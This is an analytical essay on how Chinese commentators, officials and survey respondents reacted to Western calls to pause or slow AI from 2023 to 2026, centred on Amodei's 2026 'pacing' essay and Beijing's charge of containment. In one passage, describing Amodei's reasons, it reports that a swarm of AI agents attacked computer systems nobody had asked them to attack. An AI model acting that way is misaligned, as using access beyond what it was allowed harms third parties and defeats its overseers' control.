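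The people who worked on large models were the best-informed group in the survey. The centre reports that 45.71% of them opposed the pause and 81.43% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. Both shares fit a group of 70 people, of whom 32 opposed the pause and 57 wanted the framework. (Elsewhere the centre gives 45.71% as this group's share of all opponents, but no whole number out of 173 opponents produces that percentage.) Opposition was stronger in this group than in the whole sample, as one would expect, since a pause might interrupt their work. About a quarter of them still supported the letter's request.

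Of all respondents, 514 (90.81%) wanted the compulsory framework, including 143 of the 173 who opposed the pause. Most opponents were therefore willing to put limits on AI but disliked the pause in particular. This doesn't mean they trusted the Americans, because the framework would presumably have been Chinese, and someone who thought the letter was a trick could still want Chinese rules.

In the same month, *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reported that the American and European publics "overwhelmingly" agreed that AI needs careful management, so the 90.81% is not a sign of unusual Chinese caution. Because nearly everyone gives the same answer to this question, it cannot show which respondents were suspicious.

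### Students a year later, and Americans

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, put a similar question to students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in China. Between 18 and 20 April 2024, more than a year after the letter, they collected 1,028 valid responses, 510 from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking, through online forums open only to each university's own students. Asked about pausing the development of large-scale AI worldwide for at least six months, 43.29% were against it, 35.16% were for it, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

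Americans were much keener on a pause. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing profound risks, then asked them about a six-month pause "on some kinds of AI development". The pause was strongly supported by 41% and somewhat supported by 28%, while 9% somewhat opposed it and 4% strongly opposed it.

That question gave only one side's case, so a few days later YouGov tested the wording on 1,000 adult citizens, divided at random into three groups. With no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. The third group also read the critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research, and 60% supported a pause while 20% opposed it. Each group had only about 330 people, so the margin of error was more than five points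 and the differences may be due to chance. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also polled American adults that spring, found lower support, with 51% for a pause and 25% against.

| Who answered | When | For a pause | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's respondents (either pause) | to 4 April 2023 | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Students at Tsinghua and Peking | April 2024 | 35% | 43% | 45% |
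| American adults, letter described | 3 April 2023 | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| American citizens, no arguments given | 7–11 April 2023 | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| American adults, Rethink Priorities | spring 2023 | 51% | 25% | 67% |

The last column leaves out anyone who was unsure, neutral or expected no effect, which makes the surveys only slightly easier to compare. Zeng's respondents could choose "no effect" but the Americans could not, and some Americans who expected little of a pause may have supported it anyway. The students answered after a year in which the letter had left the news and Chinese companies had released dozens of chatbots.

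Even so, a gap this wide is probably real. Suspicion of the people calling for a pause could account for some of it, but a simpler explanation is that Chinese people already saw AI more favorably, and people who think AI is mostly good will oppose a pause whoever proposes it. Corvino and Li cite an Ipsos survey, published in January 2022, in which 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, against 35% of Americans. That was more than a year before the pause letter and nine months before the sweeping chip controls.

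Eighty per cent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and 63.71% rejected the idea that it could eventually threaten the human race. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Students with these views could have opposed a pause without suspecting American motives.

One of the students' answers also fits poorly with the suspicion. Asked whether AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, 60.7% said no and 25.68% said yes. Someone who thinks American safety talk is meant to hold China back might still want cooperation on better terms, but most such people would expect little from it. However, the Chinese government says it wants cooperation, so some students may have given the approved answer.

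Corvino and Li mention the suspicion in one sentence, where they cite a December 2023 Nikkei article and write that some observers see Western "AI doomerism" as a preoccupation of rich countries, and perhaps even an attempt to hinder technological progress in the developing world. They do not attribute this view to their respondents, and none of the nine questions they report would have revealed whether respondents held it.

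The American polls don't show how many people thought the pause would favour Beijing, either. Politicians in Washington were warning that a pause would help China, but the only critics' arguments in YouGov's balanced wording were about exaggerated risks and lost benefits.

Concordia AI's October 2023 report, summarised in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, found "a significant lack of data" on what the Chinese public thought about advanced AI, and described the existing surveys as outdated, small and often imprecise. Zeng's centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, had run one of the larger ones. Its *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023) reports 1,032 valid questionnaires, collected mainly from AI students and scholars between May and July 2021, before ChatGPT and the 2023 calls.

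Polling was still scarce the following spring. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse (2024) found one relevant new poll in six months. The Paper, a state-backed news outlet in Shanghai, ran it in early March 2024, and 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to a loss of control. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and it is unclear what they took "loss of control" to mean. Zhou, Ng and Tse work for Concordia AI, and Tse had signed the extinction statement, so a poll showing Chinese alarm about AI would have suited them, but they said this one clarified nothing.

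### Chinese articles on four Western essays

A researcher on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI, and reported the results in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

All four essays appeared after 2023. They are a harder test than the pause letter because a reader looking for a wish to hold China back would find it more easily in them than in anything published in the spring of 2023. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argues for keeping American dominance through a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who released the extinction statement, discusses how states might deter one another from building superintelligence.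 "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the United States and China. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the extinction statement and is a prominent supporter of the chip controls, treats the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

Of the 61 Chinese sources, 52 (85%) took no position on what they described. AI Frontiers does not break down the other nine. Even if all nine accused the essayists of a competitive motive, which is unlikely, they would make up 15% of the sources.

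The coverage looks less calm given what editors left out. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources, about 26, mentioned it, nearly always in passing. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial site, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, published the "AI 2027" timeline with everything about China removed.

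Readers of these versions had little reason to suspect Amodei of wanting to hold China back, because the passages that might have made them suspicious had been left out. The neutral tone is therefore poor evidence that Chinese readers would take the full text calmly. It does suggest that the editors were not looking for a grievance, since someone who wanted to expose American safety advocates as enemies of China would have highlighted those passages.

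AI Frontiers attributes most of the cuts to individual editors and contributors censoring themselves, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some of the sources discussed the hostile passages. Editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than about geopolitics. The count is better evidence about 2024 to 2026, when Chinese developers were closer to the frontier, than about the 2023 calls.

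### Sorting twelve statements from 2023

No similar count seems to exist for the three calls of 2023. A small count shows how much the result depends on who counts.

A statement is included if somebody in China made it in 2023 in response to one of the calls. Each falls into one of five groups. "Motive alleged" means the speaker makes a claim about why the callers acted, so saying only that a pause would hurt China does not qualify. The other four groups are for statements that China must catch up, that a pause is futile, that the risk is overstated, or that the speaker supports the call.

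| Group | Statements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Motive alleged | The research fellow writing in Global Times in June | 1 |
| Must catch up | Zhou Hongyi of 360; Shen Dou of Baidu | 2 |
| Pause futile | The Tsinghua centre's note of 7 April; Du Lan of iFlytek; the respondent who called the pause "just a show" | 3 |
| Risk overstated | Yunfeng Zhang of EqualOcean; the practitioners who told the South China Morning Post that the letter sowed fear | 2 |
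| Support | China Daily's comment; Gong's article of April; Zeng Yi in Wenhui Bao | 3 |
| None of these | Jin Xianmin | 1 |

Jin is included because real statements don't always fit. He wanted human civilisation to keep moving forward, which is neither a claim about China's position nor a denial of the danger. Shen Dou barely meets the rule. His advice to move fast was for his own industry, but China Daily presented Baidu as one of the companies that did not want a pause.

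By this sorting, one statement in twelve alleges a motive. The total rises quickly as the definition of suspicion loosens:

| What counts as suspicion | Share of all 12 | Share of the 9 that did not support a call |
|---|---|---|
| Motive alleged | 1 (8%) | 11% |
| The same, plus "must catch up" | 3 (25%) | 33% |
| The same, plus "just a show" | 4 (33%) | 44% |
| Every statement outside the support group | 9 (75%) | 100% |

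Counting the catch-up objection as suspicion raises the total from one to three out of eleven. It also reverses Zhou's position, since he wrote that a moratorium would not hinder China's own models. The fellow never mentioned the pause letter, so if the count covers only that letter, the total is none out of eleven for alleged motives and two out of eleven with the catch-up objection added.

The percentages come from twelve statements that happened to reach a newspaper or website, not from a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate Chinese opinion. But they do show how someone could sincerely report that many Chinese commentators saw the pause as a ploy after finding no more than one who said so.

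Other coding choices matter nearly as much. A coder who had read only Liu's report, in which Zhou "dismissed concerns", would put him under "risk overstated". One who had read only Global Times would put him under "must catch up", and one who had read his prediction of a new species might hesitate over both. Zeng supported the pause but thought six months was too short, so a strict coder could put him under "futile". The table leaves out Robin Li's warning about losing control of AI, reported by Concordia AI, because he was not replying to any of the calls. Including statements that were not replies would add his warning, but it would also add the Chinese ambassador's attack at the United Nations on technological hegemony, so the balance would stay about the same.

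A keyword search would be worse than any of these. A search for articles containing "China", "pause" and "ulterior motive" would quickly find Das, who attributed a shared ulterior motive to Musk and China in a headline of 5 April 2023. He was accusing the letter's Chinese supporters, which is the opposite of the claim the search was meant to test.

### What people would not print or say

Suspicion of American motives was not a forbidden view in China, so censorship is less likely to have made it look rarer than it was. Every month, officials accused Washington of suppressing Chinese technology, and Global Times printed the charge that the extinction statement was meant to hold China back. A commentator who thought the pause letter was a plot against China could have said so with little political risk. The scarcity of such articles in 2023 is therefore better evidence that the suspicion was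 rare than a scarcity of complaints about the internet regulator would be that few people objected to it.

Silence isn't conclusive evidence that the suspicion was rare, because people had other reasons to keep quiet. The editors who cut China out of Amodei's essay were avoiding the whole subject of rivalry with the United States, and might have cut a Chinese accusation as readily as an American one. Company heads who hoped to buy American chips, or raised money from American investors, didn't want to start a dispute over an open letter. Scientists who worked with foreigners had reason not to offend their colleagues.

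Surveys have a related problem, because respondents may give safe answers. Corvino and Li found this difficult to control for. Their respondents were anonymous but submitted their WeChat IDs to collect a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. Corvino and Li think their questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States were the ones with political implications, and the results on both matched official preferences. The pause was a safer topic, at least in 2023, when state newspapers were printing both sides. Zeng's anonymous questionnaire asked for less personal information, though anyone who knew he was running it could guess which answer he preferred.

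Outsiders cannot know what people thought in private. Officials who saw the calls as a manoeuvre may have said so in internal papers that no outsider will read for decades. Ordinary users may have said so on Weibo or Zhihu, and a count of posts from the first week after the letter would be the most useful addition to this evidence. The count would have to allow for posts deleted by users or platforms, and for a few prolific nationalists who can make an uncommon opinion look common.

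Translation further filters the evidence. Ten of the twelve statements in the table are available in English, several of them from newspapers that Beijing publishes for foreigners. Editors of these newspapers may soften accusations to look reasonable or sharpen them to make a point to Washington, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which they have done. Concordia AI runs a website of translated expert writings on AI risk, which naturally gives its readers the impression that many Chinese experts are worried. A foreign journalist looking for conflict would translate different statements. Either selection could mislead readers even if every translation were accurate.

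The ambiguity of *anquan* also makes the survey results harder to interpret. Respondents who wanted a compulsory "safety" framework in April 2023 may have been thinking of machines out of control, leaked data or forbidden content, and readers cannot tell which from the English version of Zeng's survey.

These surveys can't show how common the suspicion was, because their respondents were not chosen at random and nobody asked them why they thought the letter had been written. Sample size was a smaller problem, since a random sample of 566 people would measure an opinion held by one person in ten to within about two and a half percentage points. A poll that fixed both flaws today would not show what people thought in 2023, because respondents would be answering after three more years of chip controls and with Chinese models close to the frontier.

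## Why a 2026 call to slow down was denounced as containment

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. The next day Global Times accused him of trying to contain China, and more accusations followed that week. The charge was easy to make because the same essay asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China and to widen the American lead. Critics of the 2023 calls had to infer any intent to hold China back. Comparing the essay with those calls helps show which features of a proposal provoke the charge, although much else had changed in three years.

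### What Amodei asked for

Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 but did not favour a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

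His remedy, "pacing", is for companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and for outsiders to confirm that they have done so. First, each company would admit a permanent team from an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models, and give it the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

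Amodei's call to slow down came with conditions concerning China. *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, summarises his reasoning. If democracies held back their AI believing China was doing the same, and China then broke the arrangement, its systems might become strong enough to give it geopolitical dominance. So Amodei wanted democracies to stay ahead while they slowed down. He asked the United States not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, to stop companies in authoritarian countries from "distilling" American models (training other models on their outputs) without permission, and to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted the lead to be "as large as possible".

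The slowdown and the restrictions are linked, because the more Washington slows Chinese laboratories, the more American laboratories can slow down without losing their lead. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and work at half their usual pace for a year. They make six months' progress while Chinese laboratories make twelve, and the lead disappears. If chip limits halve the Chinese pace too, the lead stays at six months. If the limits cut it to a quarter, the lead grows to nine months.

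An American official could call that prudent, but a Chinese official would notice that China was bearing the burden of a slowdown it had not agreed to. Amodei also went further than the calculation requires, since keeping a lead is enough to prevent China from overtaking. He thought the measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. He could answer that a bigger lead would allow more time for safety work, but widening it was still one of his stated aims.

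### The replies from Beijing

On 13 September, Global Times published an article calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". It said Amodei's true agenda was to curb China's AI with technological barriers and a monopoly on rules, preserve Washington's hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. The Beijing city government's newspaper reposted the article that day as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a headline that says America's "tech right" is taking aim at Chinese AI. Laurie Chen's Reuters report, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, calls the article an editorial, which would make it the newspaper's own opinion, while the Hong Kong outlet HK01 calls it a commentary in *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*.

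Global Times described the essay's position on chips accurately. Its claim that China would be excluded from global governance was wrong, or at least incomplete, because the essay's third step asks for coordination with China. According to HK01's summary, Global Times had noticed this and thought Amodei wanted to choke off China first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards, on conditions. That is a fair account of the order he proposed, and a much better objection than the claim about exclusion. The article also accepted that fast progress in AI had brought a real danger of losing control, and argued that cutting China out would make that danger worse.

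Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was much milder on 14 September. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, in the translation given by The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. The Chinese for "fearmongering", as United Daily News quotes it, is closer to "spreading all sorts of threat narratives". Guo was probably objecting to talk of a Chinese threat rather than to warnings about AI itself, because a Reuters reporter had asked him about people, Elon Musk among them, who wanted a slowdown and also thought a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger national security. His quoted answer names nobody and does not claim that anybody's concern for safety was a pretext.

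Global Times attributed Amodei's call to commercial interests in a second article that day, which People's Daily's English site carried as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought Amodei contradicted himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance pointed to competition from Chinese open-source models and thought Amodei wanted to protect his company's advantage. Three years earlier, her institute had published Stuart Russell's argument for pausing AI experiments.

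Liu Shaoshan directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei. He argued more generally that a company whose product seems likely to decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry. He still wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously.

The most careful version of the charge came from Hu Xijin, the former editor of Global Times, in a column of 14 September. The title of *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) calls Amodei's slowdown a cage for Chinese AI. Yet Hu writes that he believes Amodei does want to remove the risk, and that he respects the people in Chinese technology circles who took the proposal as a precaution on behalf of humanity. He objects that Amodei was also pursuing containment, an aim he describes as "open, and strong".

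Unlike those who read a competitive motive into the 2023 safety calls, Hu did not need to uncover a hidden purpose. He could cite what the essay says about the chip ban, the measures against distillation and the protection of model weights. His argument is weaker where it goes beyond the essay. He claims that Anthropic and OpenAI need Chinese AI to slow down because it is cheap and nearly as good, but this fits poorly with Amodei's first two steps, which would slow only American and allied companies. He ends by claiming, without evidence, that there are "dark" things in Amodei's heart.

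### A charge against both sides

By 16 September Global Times had extended the accusation to Amodei's American opponents. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, experts argued that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both aimed to contain China. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also stressed staying ahead. The experts were right that Amodei and these officials all wanted an American lead.

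The Chinese critics were wrong to dismiss the American disagreement over slowing AI as unreal. President Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. If asking for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, the critics can't be objecting to the speed of American research, and no American position on speed could count as evidence against their charge.

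One of the experts, Ma Jihua, did make a testable prediction. He said that no company would really slow down, and that each wanted the others to stop while it kept going. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Outside evaluators make a slowdown easier to check, but a company can admit them and still train at full speed, so their presence does not yet refute Ma's prediction.

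### Whether the Commerce Ministry replied

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) appears to be mistaken in reporting that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. The claim would matter if true, because the ministry handles China's trade disputes and could retaliate.

The ministry had used almost exactly those words on 9 September, three days before the essay came out. The statement, translated in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, answered an advisory in which three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Korea Times also links the remarks to the advisory, not to Amodei. The quotation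 probably reached the later story because Global Times repeated it as background.

The ministry had already made this complaint in July, when it accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" after American officials threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to *中方強硬回擊美AI制裁威脅 批美「人工智慧霸權」與雙重標準*, a report by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay the day after Amodei's, accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. His other main worry was that hostile forces could use AI against China's infrastructure and political system. The Korea Times' account of Chen's essay does not mention the slowdown, and a minister is unlikely to have written it overnight, so Guo's is the only official reply to Amodei's essay that is easy to confirm.

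### Four proposals side by side

The table compares what each caller asked for. The entry on Altman describes his Senate testimony, including his answers to questions.

| | Names China | Chip limits | Whom it binds | Who verifies | Who keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No | None, but asks for tracking of large pools of computing power | Any laboratory going beyond GPT-4, so OpenAI first | Unspecified; outside experts would audit the safety protocols | Letter silent; the organisers said six months was too short for others to catch up |
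| Altman's licence, May 2023 | Yes, as a reason to keep rules light | None requested, but he saw American power over chips as a way to spread standards | Developers above a threshold | A licensing agency and independent experts | The United States |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No | None | Nobody | Nobody | Silent |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Yes, 12 times by Global Times' count | Yes, on chips and chipmaking equipment | Anthropic now, then companies in democracies, then China if it agrees | Embedded evaluators such as METR | The United States, by a wider margin |

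The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", to which Amodei links his use of the phrase, would be the best comparison because it appeared in the same year. A Chinese denunciation of it is hard to find. Hu and Qi do not mention it, although a second example would have helped their case if they thought every call to slow down was a trick. This lack of criticism is weak evidence, since the letter may have had few Chinese readers.

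In his testimony, Altman named China and said the United States must lead, as the essay does, but no well-known Chinese company head seems to have objected. Naming China and wanting to stay ahead were therefore not enough to bring on the charge of containment in 2023. The essay also explicitly requests that the American government restrict China, and the Chinese critics keep returning to that request. Global Times and Hu list the same three measures as evidence, and Xiang bases his charge of contradiction on them.

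The essay is stronger on verification than the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement, neither of which proposed placing evaluators inside laboratories. But Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, an American organization, and Beijing would be unlikely to give it full access to a Chinese laboratory. Beijing would have equal reason to doubt a METR report that cleared an American one. Amodei acknowledges that checking compliance across borders would be hard. He cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but they answer to a government that already has authority over the bank.

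### Other explanations

Three other things had changed since 2023, and each might explain the hostility without the chip passage.

Chinese laboratories had nearly caught up. Hu puts the gap at three to six months, compared with the 24 months people were discussing in 2023, and Qi cites a Stanford figure of 2.7 per cent for the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. Ma inferred that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will want everybody to slow down. The narrower gap makes that motive more believable. It also means that a slowdown covering both countries would deprive Chinese companies of the chance to take the lead, whereas the 2023 pause would have left them free to catch up.

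The narrower gap between American and Chinese AI cannot explain the charge alone, because some Chinese scientists, including Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, were still issuing warnings alongside Western colleagues in 2026. The comparison is imperfect, since those scientists had long-standing commitments that Global Times does not share. The gap may also have contributed indirectly, by giving advocates of a slowdown more reason to ask for restrictions on China. With a two-year lead, American laboratories could have worked at half speed for a year and still been 18 months ahead. With a six-month lead, the same slowdown would let China catch up, so advocates need such restrictions, at least to persuade Washington.

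Worse relations between the governments may also explain the reaction. Fudan University's page on the year's tensions lists a White House memorandum on distillation and a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment. The security agencies' advisory came out four days before the essay. Chinese newspapers were therefore already discussing American attempts to block Chinese AI when Amodei called for more such attempts.

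Relations were mixed, though. NDTV reports that Trump and Xi had a truce under which China supplied rare earths, metals that American weapons and electronics need, in return for lower tariffs, and that Washington seemed likely to extend it. Trump was also willing to sell China some fairly advanced Nvidia chips. Amodei was asking for stricter treatment of China than his own government was then giving it. In April 2023, six months after the sweeping chip controls, two Chinese state newspapers still supported the pause letter, so bad relations do not automatically discredit a call to slow down.

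Amodei also ran a company that Chinese models were threatening. Xiao and Liu both used this in their arguments, and some Americans agreed with them. People's Daily quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei wanted to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Amodei's promise that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage" gave such critics some support. But Altman, who ran a larger competitor and endorsed Amodei's call within a day or so, was treated much more gently. Hu writes that even Altman had never publicly accused China's open-source models, and presents Amodei as the most extreme Cold War thinker in American AI.

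That singles out Anthropic's policy towards China as the difference, and the company had been attacked over it before anybody there proposed a slowdown. On 14 May, during an earlier US-China meeting, Anthropic released a paper on which country would lead in AI by 2028. Science and Technology Daily (2026), which had published Gong's articles in favour of the pause letter, then accused the company of advising Washington on how to contain China for its own commercial benefit. It also noted that Anthropic was recruiting geopolitical analysts on salaries of up to $295,000. Outside China, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the English-language newsletter ChinAI, compared the company's certainty on the subject to religious dogma.

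The May attack is the clearest evidence on the question, because the paper argued for keeping advanced chips from China and drew the same accusation without calling for a slowdown. When Amodei added a slowdown in September, his critics treated it as more of the same policy. The state of relations, the narrower gap and his business interests probably made the accusation louder and easier to believe. Had the essay left out the restrictions, it would still have met some hostility, because Ma treated the slowdown itself as a way to put pressure on competitors. But Hu, who accepted that Amodei cared about safety, would have had very little to object to.

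### The talks went ahead

Beijing was angry but still willing to talk to Washington about AI. In its statement of 9 September, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking hegemony and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies. It also said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI, as the two presidents had already agreed. Reuters reported that officials planned mid-month talks on the risks of frontier AI.

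Trump and Xi met on 24 September. The next day Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The governments expected to hold the next exchange by November. Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay.

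So the accusation and the talks were compatible, at least at this level, partly because the accusation was mostly aimed at a private citizen whom Trump was also attacking. Beijing could agree to talks without withdrawing anything it had said about Anthropic. The presidents had also agreed on the talks before Amodei wrote his essay, for reasons that went well beyond AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the first such dialogue two years earlier, told NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against everything else between them, including rare earths and the war in Iran.

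An incident channel is also fairly easy to agree on. It doesn't limit anyone's training or give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory, and a government that distrusts its rival has good reason to want prompt news of the rival's accidents. The announcement does not settle the harder question of whether the charge of containment would block a joint slowdown.

There are signs that it would affect the terms. Shortly before the essay appeared, Yuyuantantian, a social media account belonging to China's state broadcaster, discussed the coming dialogue in a post called "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes the post's warning that Washington wanted its own "safety boundaries", partly defined by American companies, to become the world's default rules. The post told readers to treat the talks as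 a continuation of the older disputes over technology, but it did not tell Beijing to stay away.

In an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research centre, asked what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help with the safety of frontier models while denying it the computing power to build them. Beijing was bound to ask the same question. In his November essay, Amodei again asks for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", but he gives no answer that a Chinese negotiator could present to Beijing.
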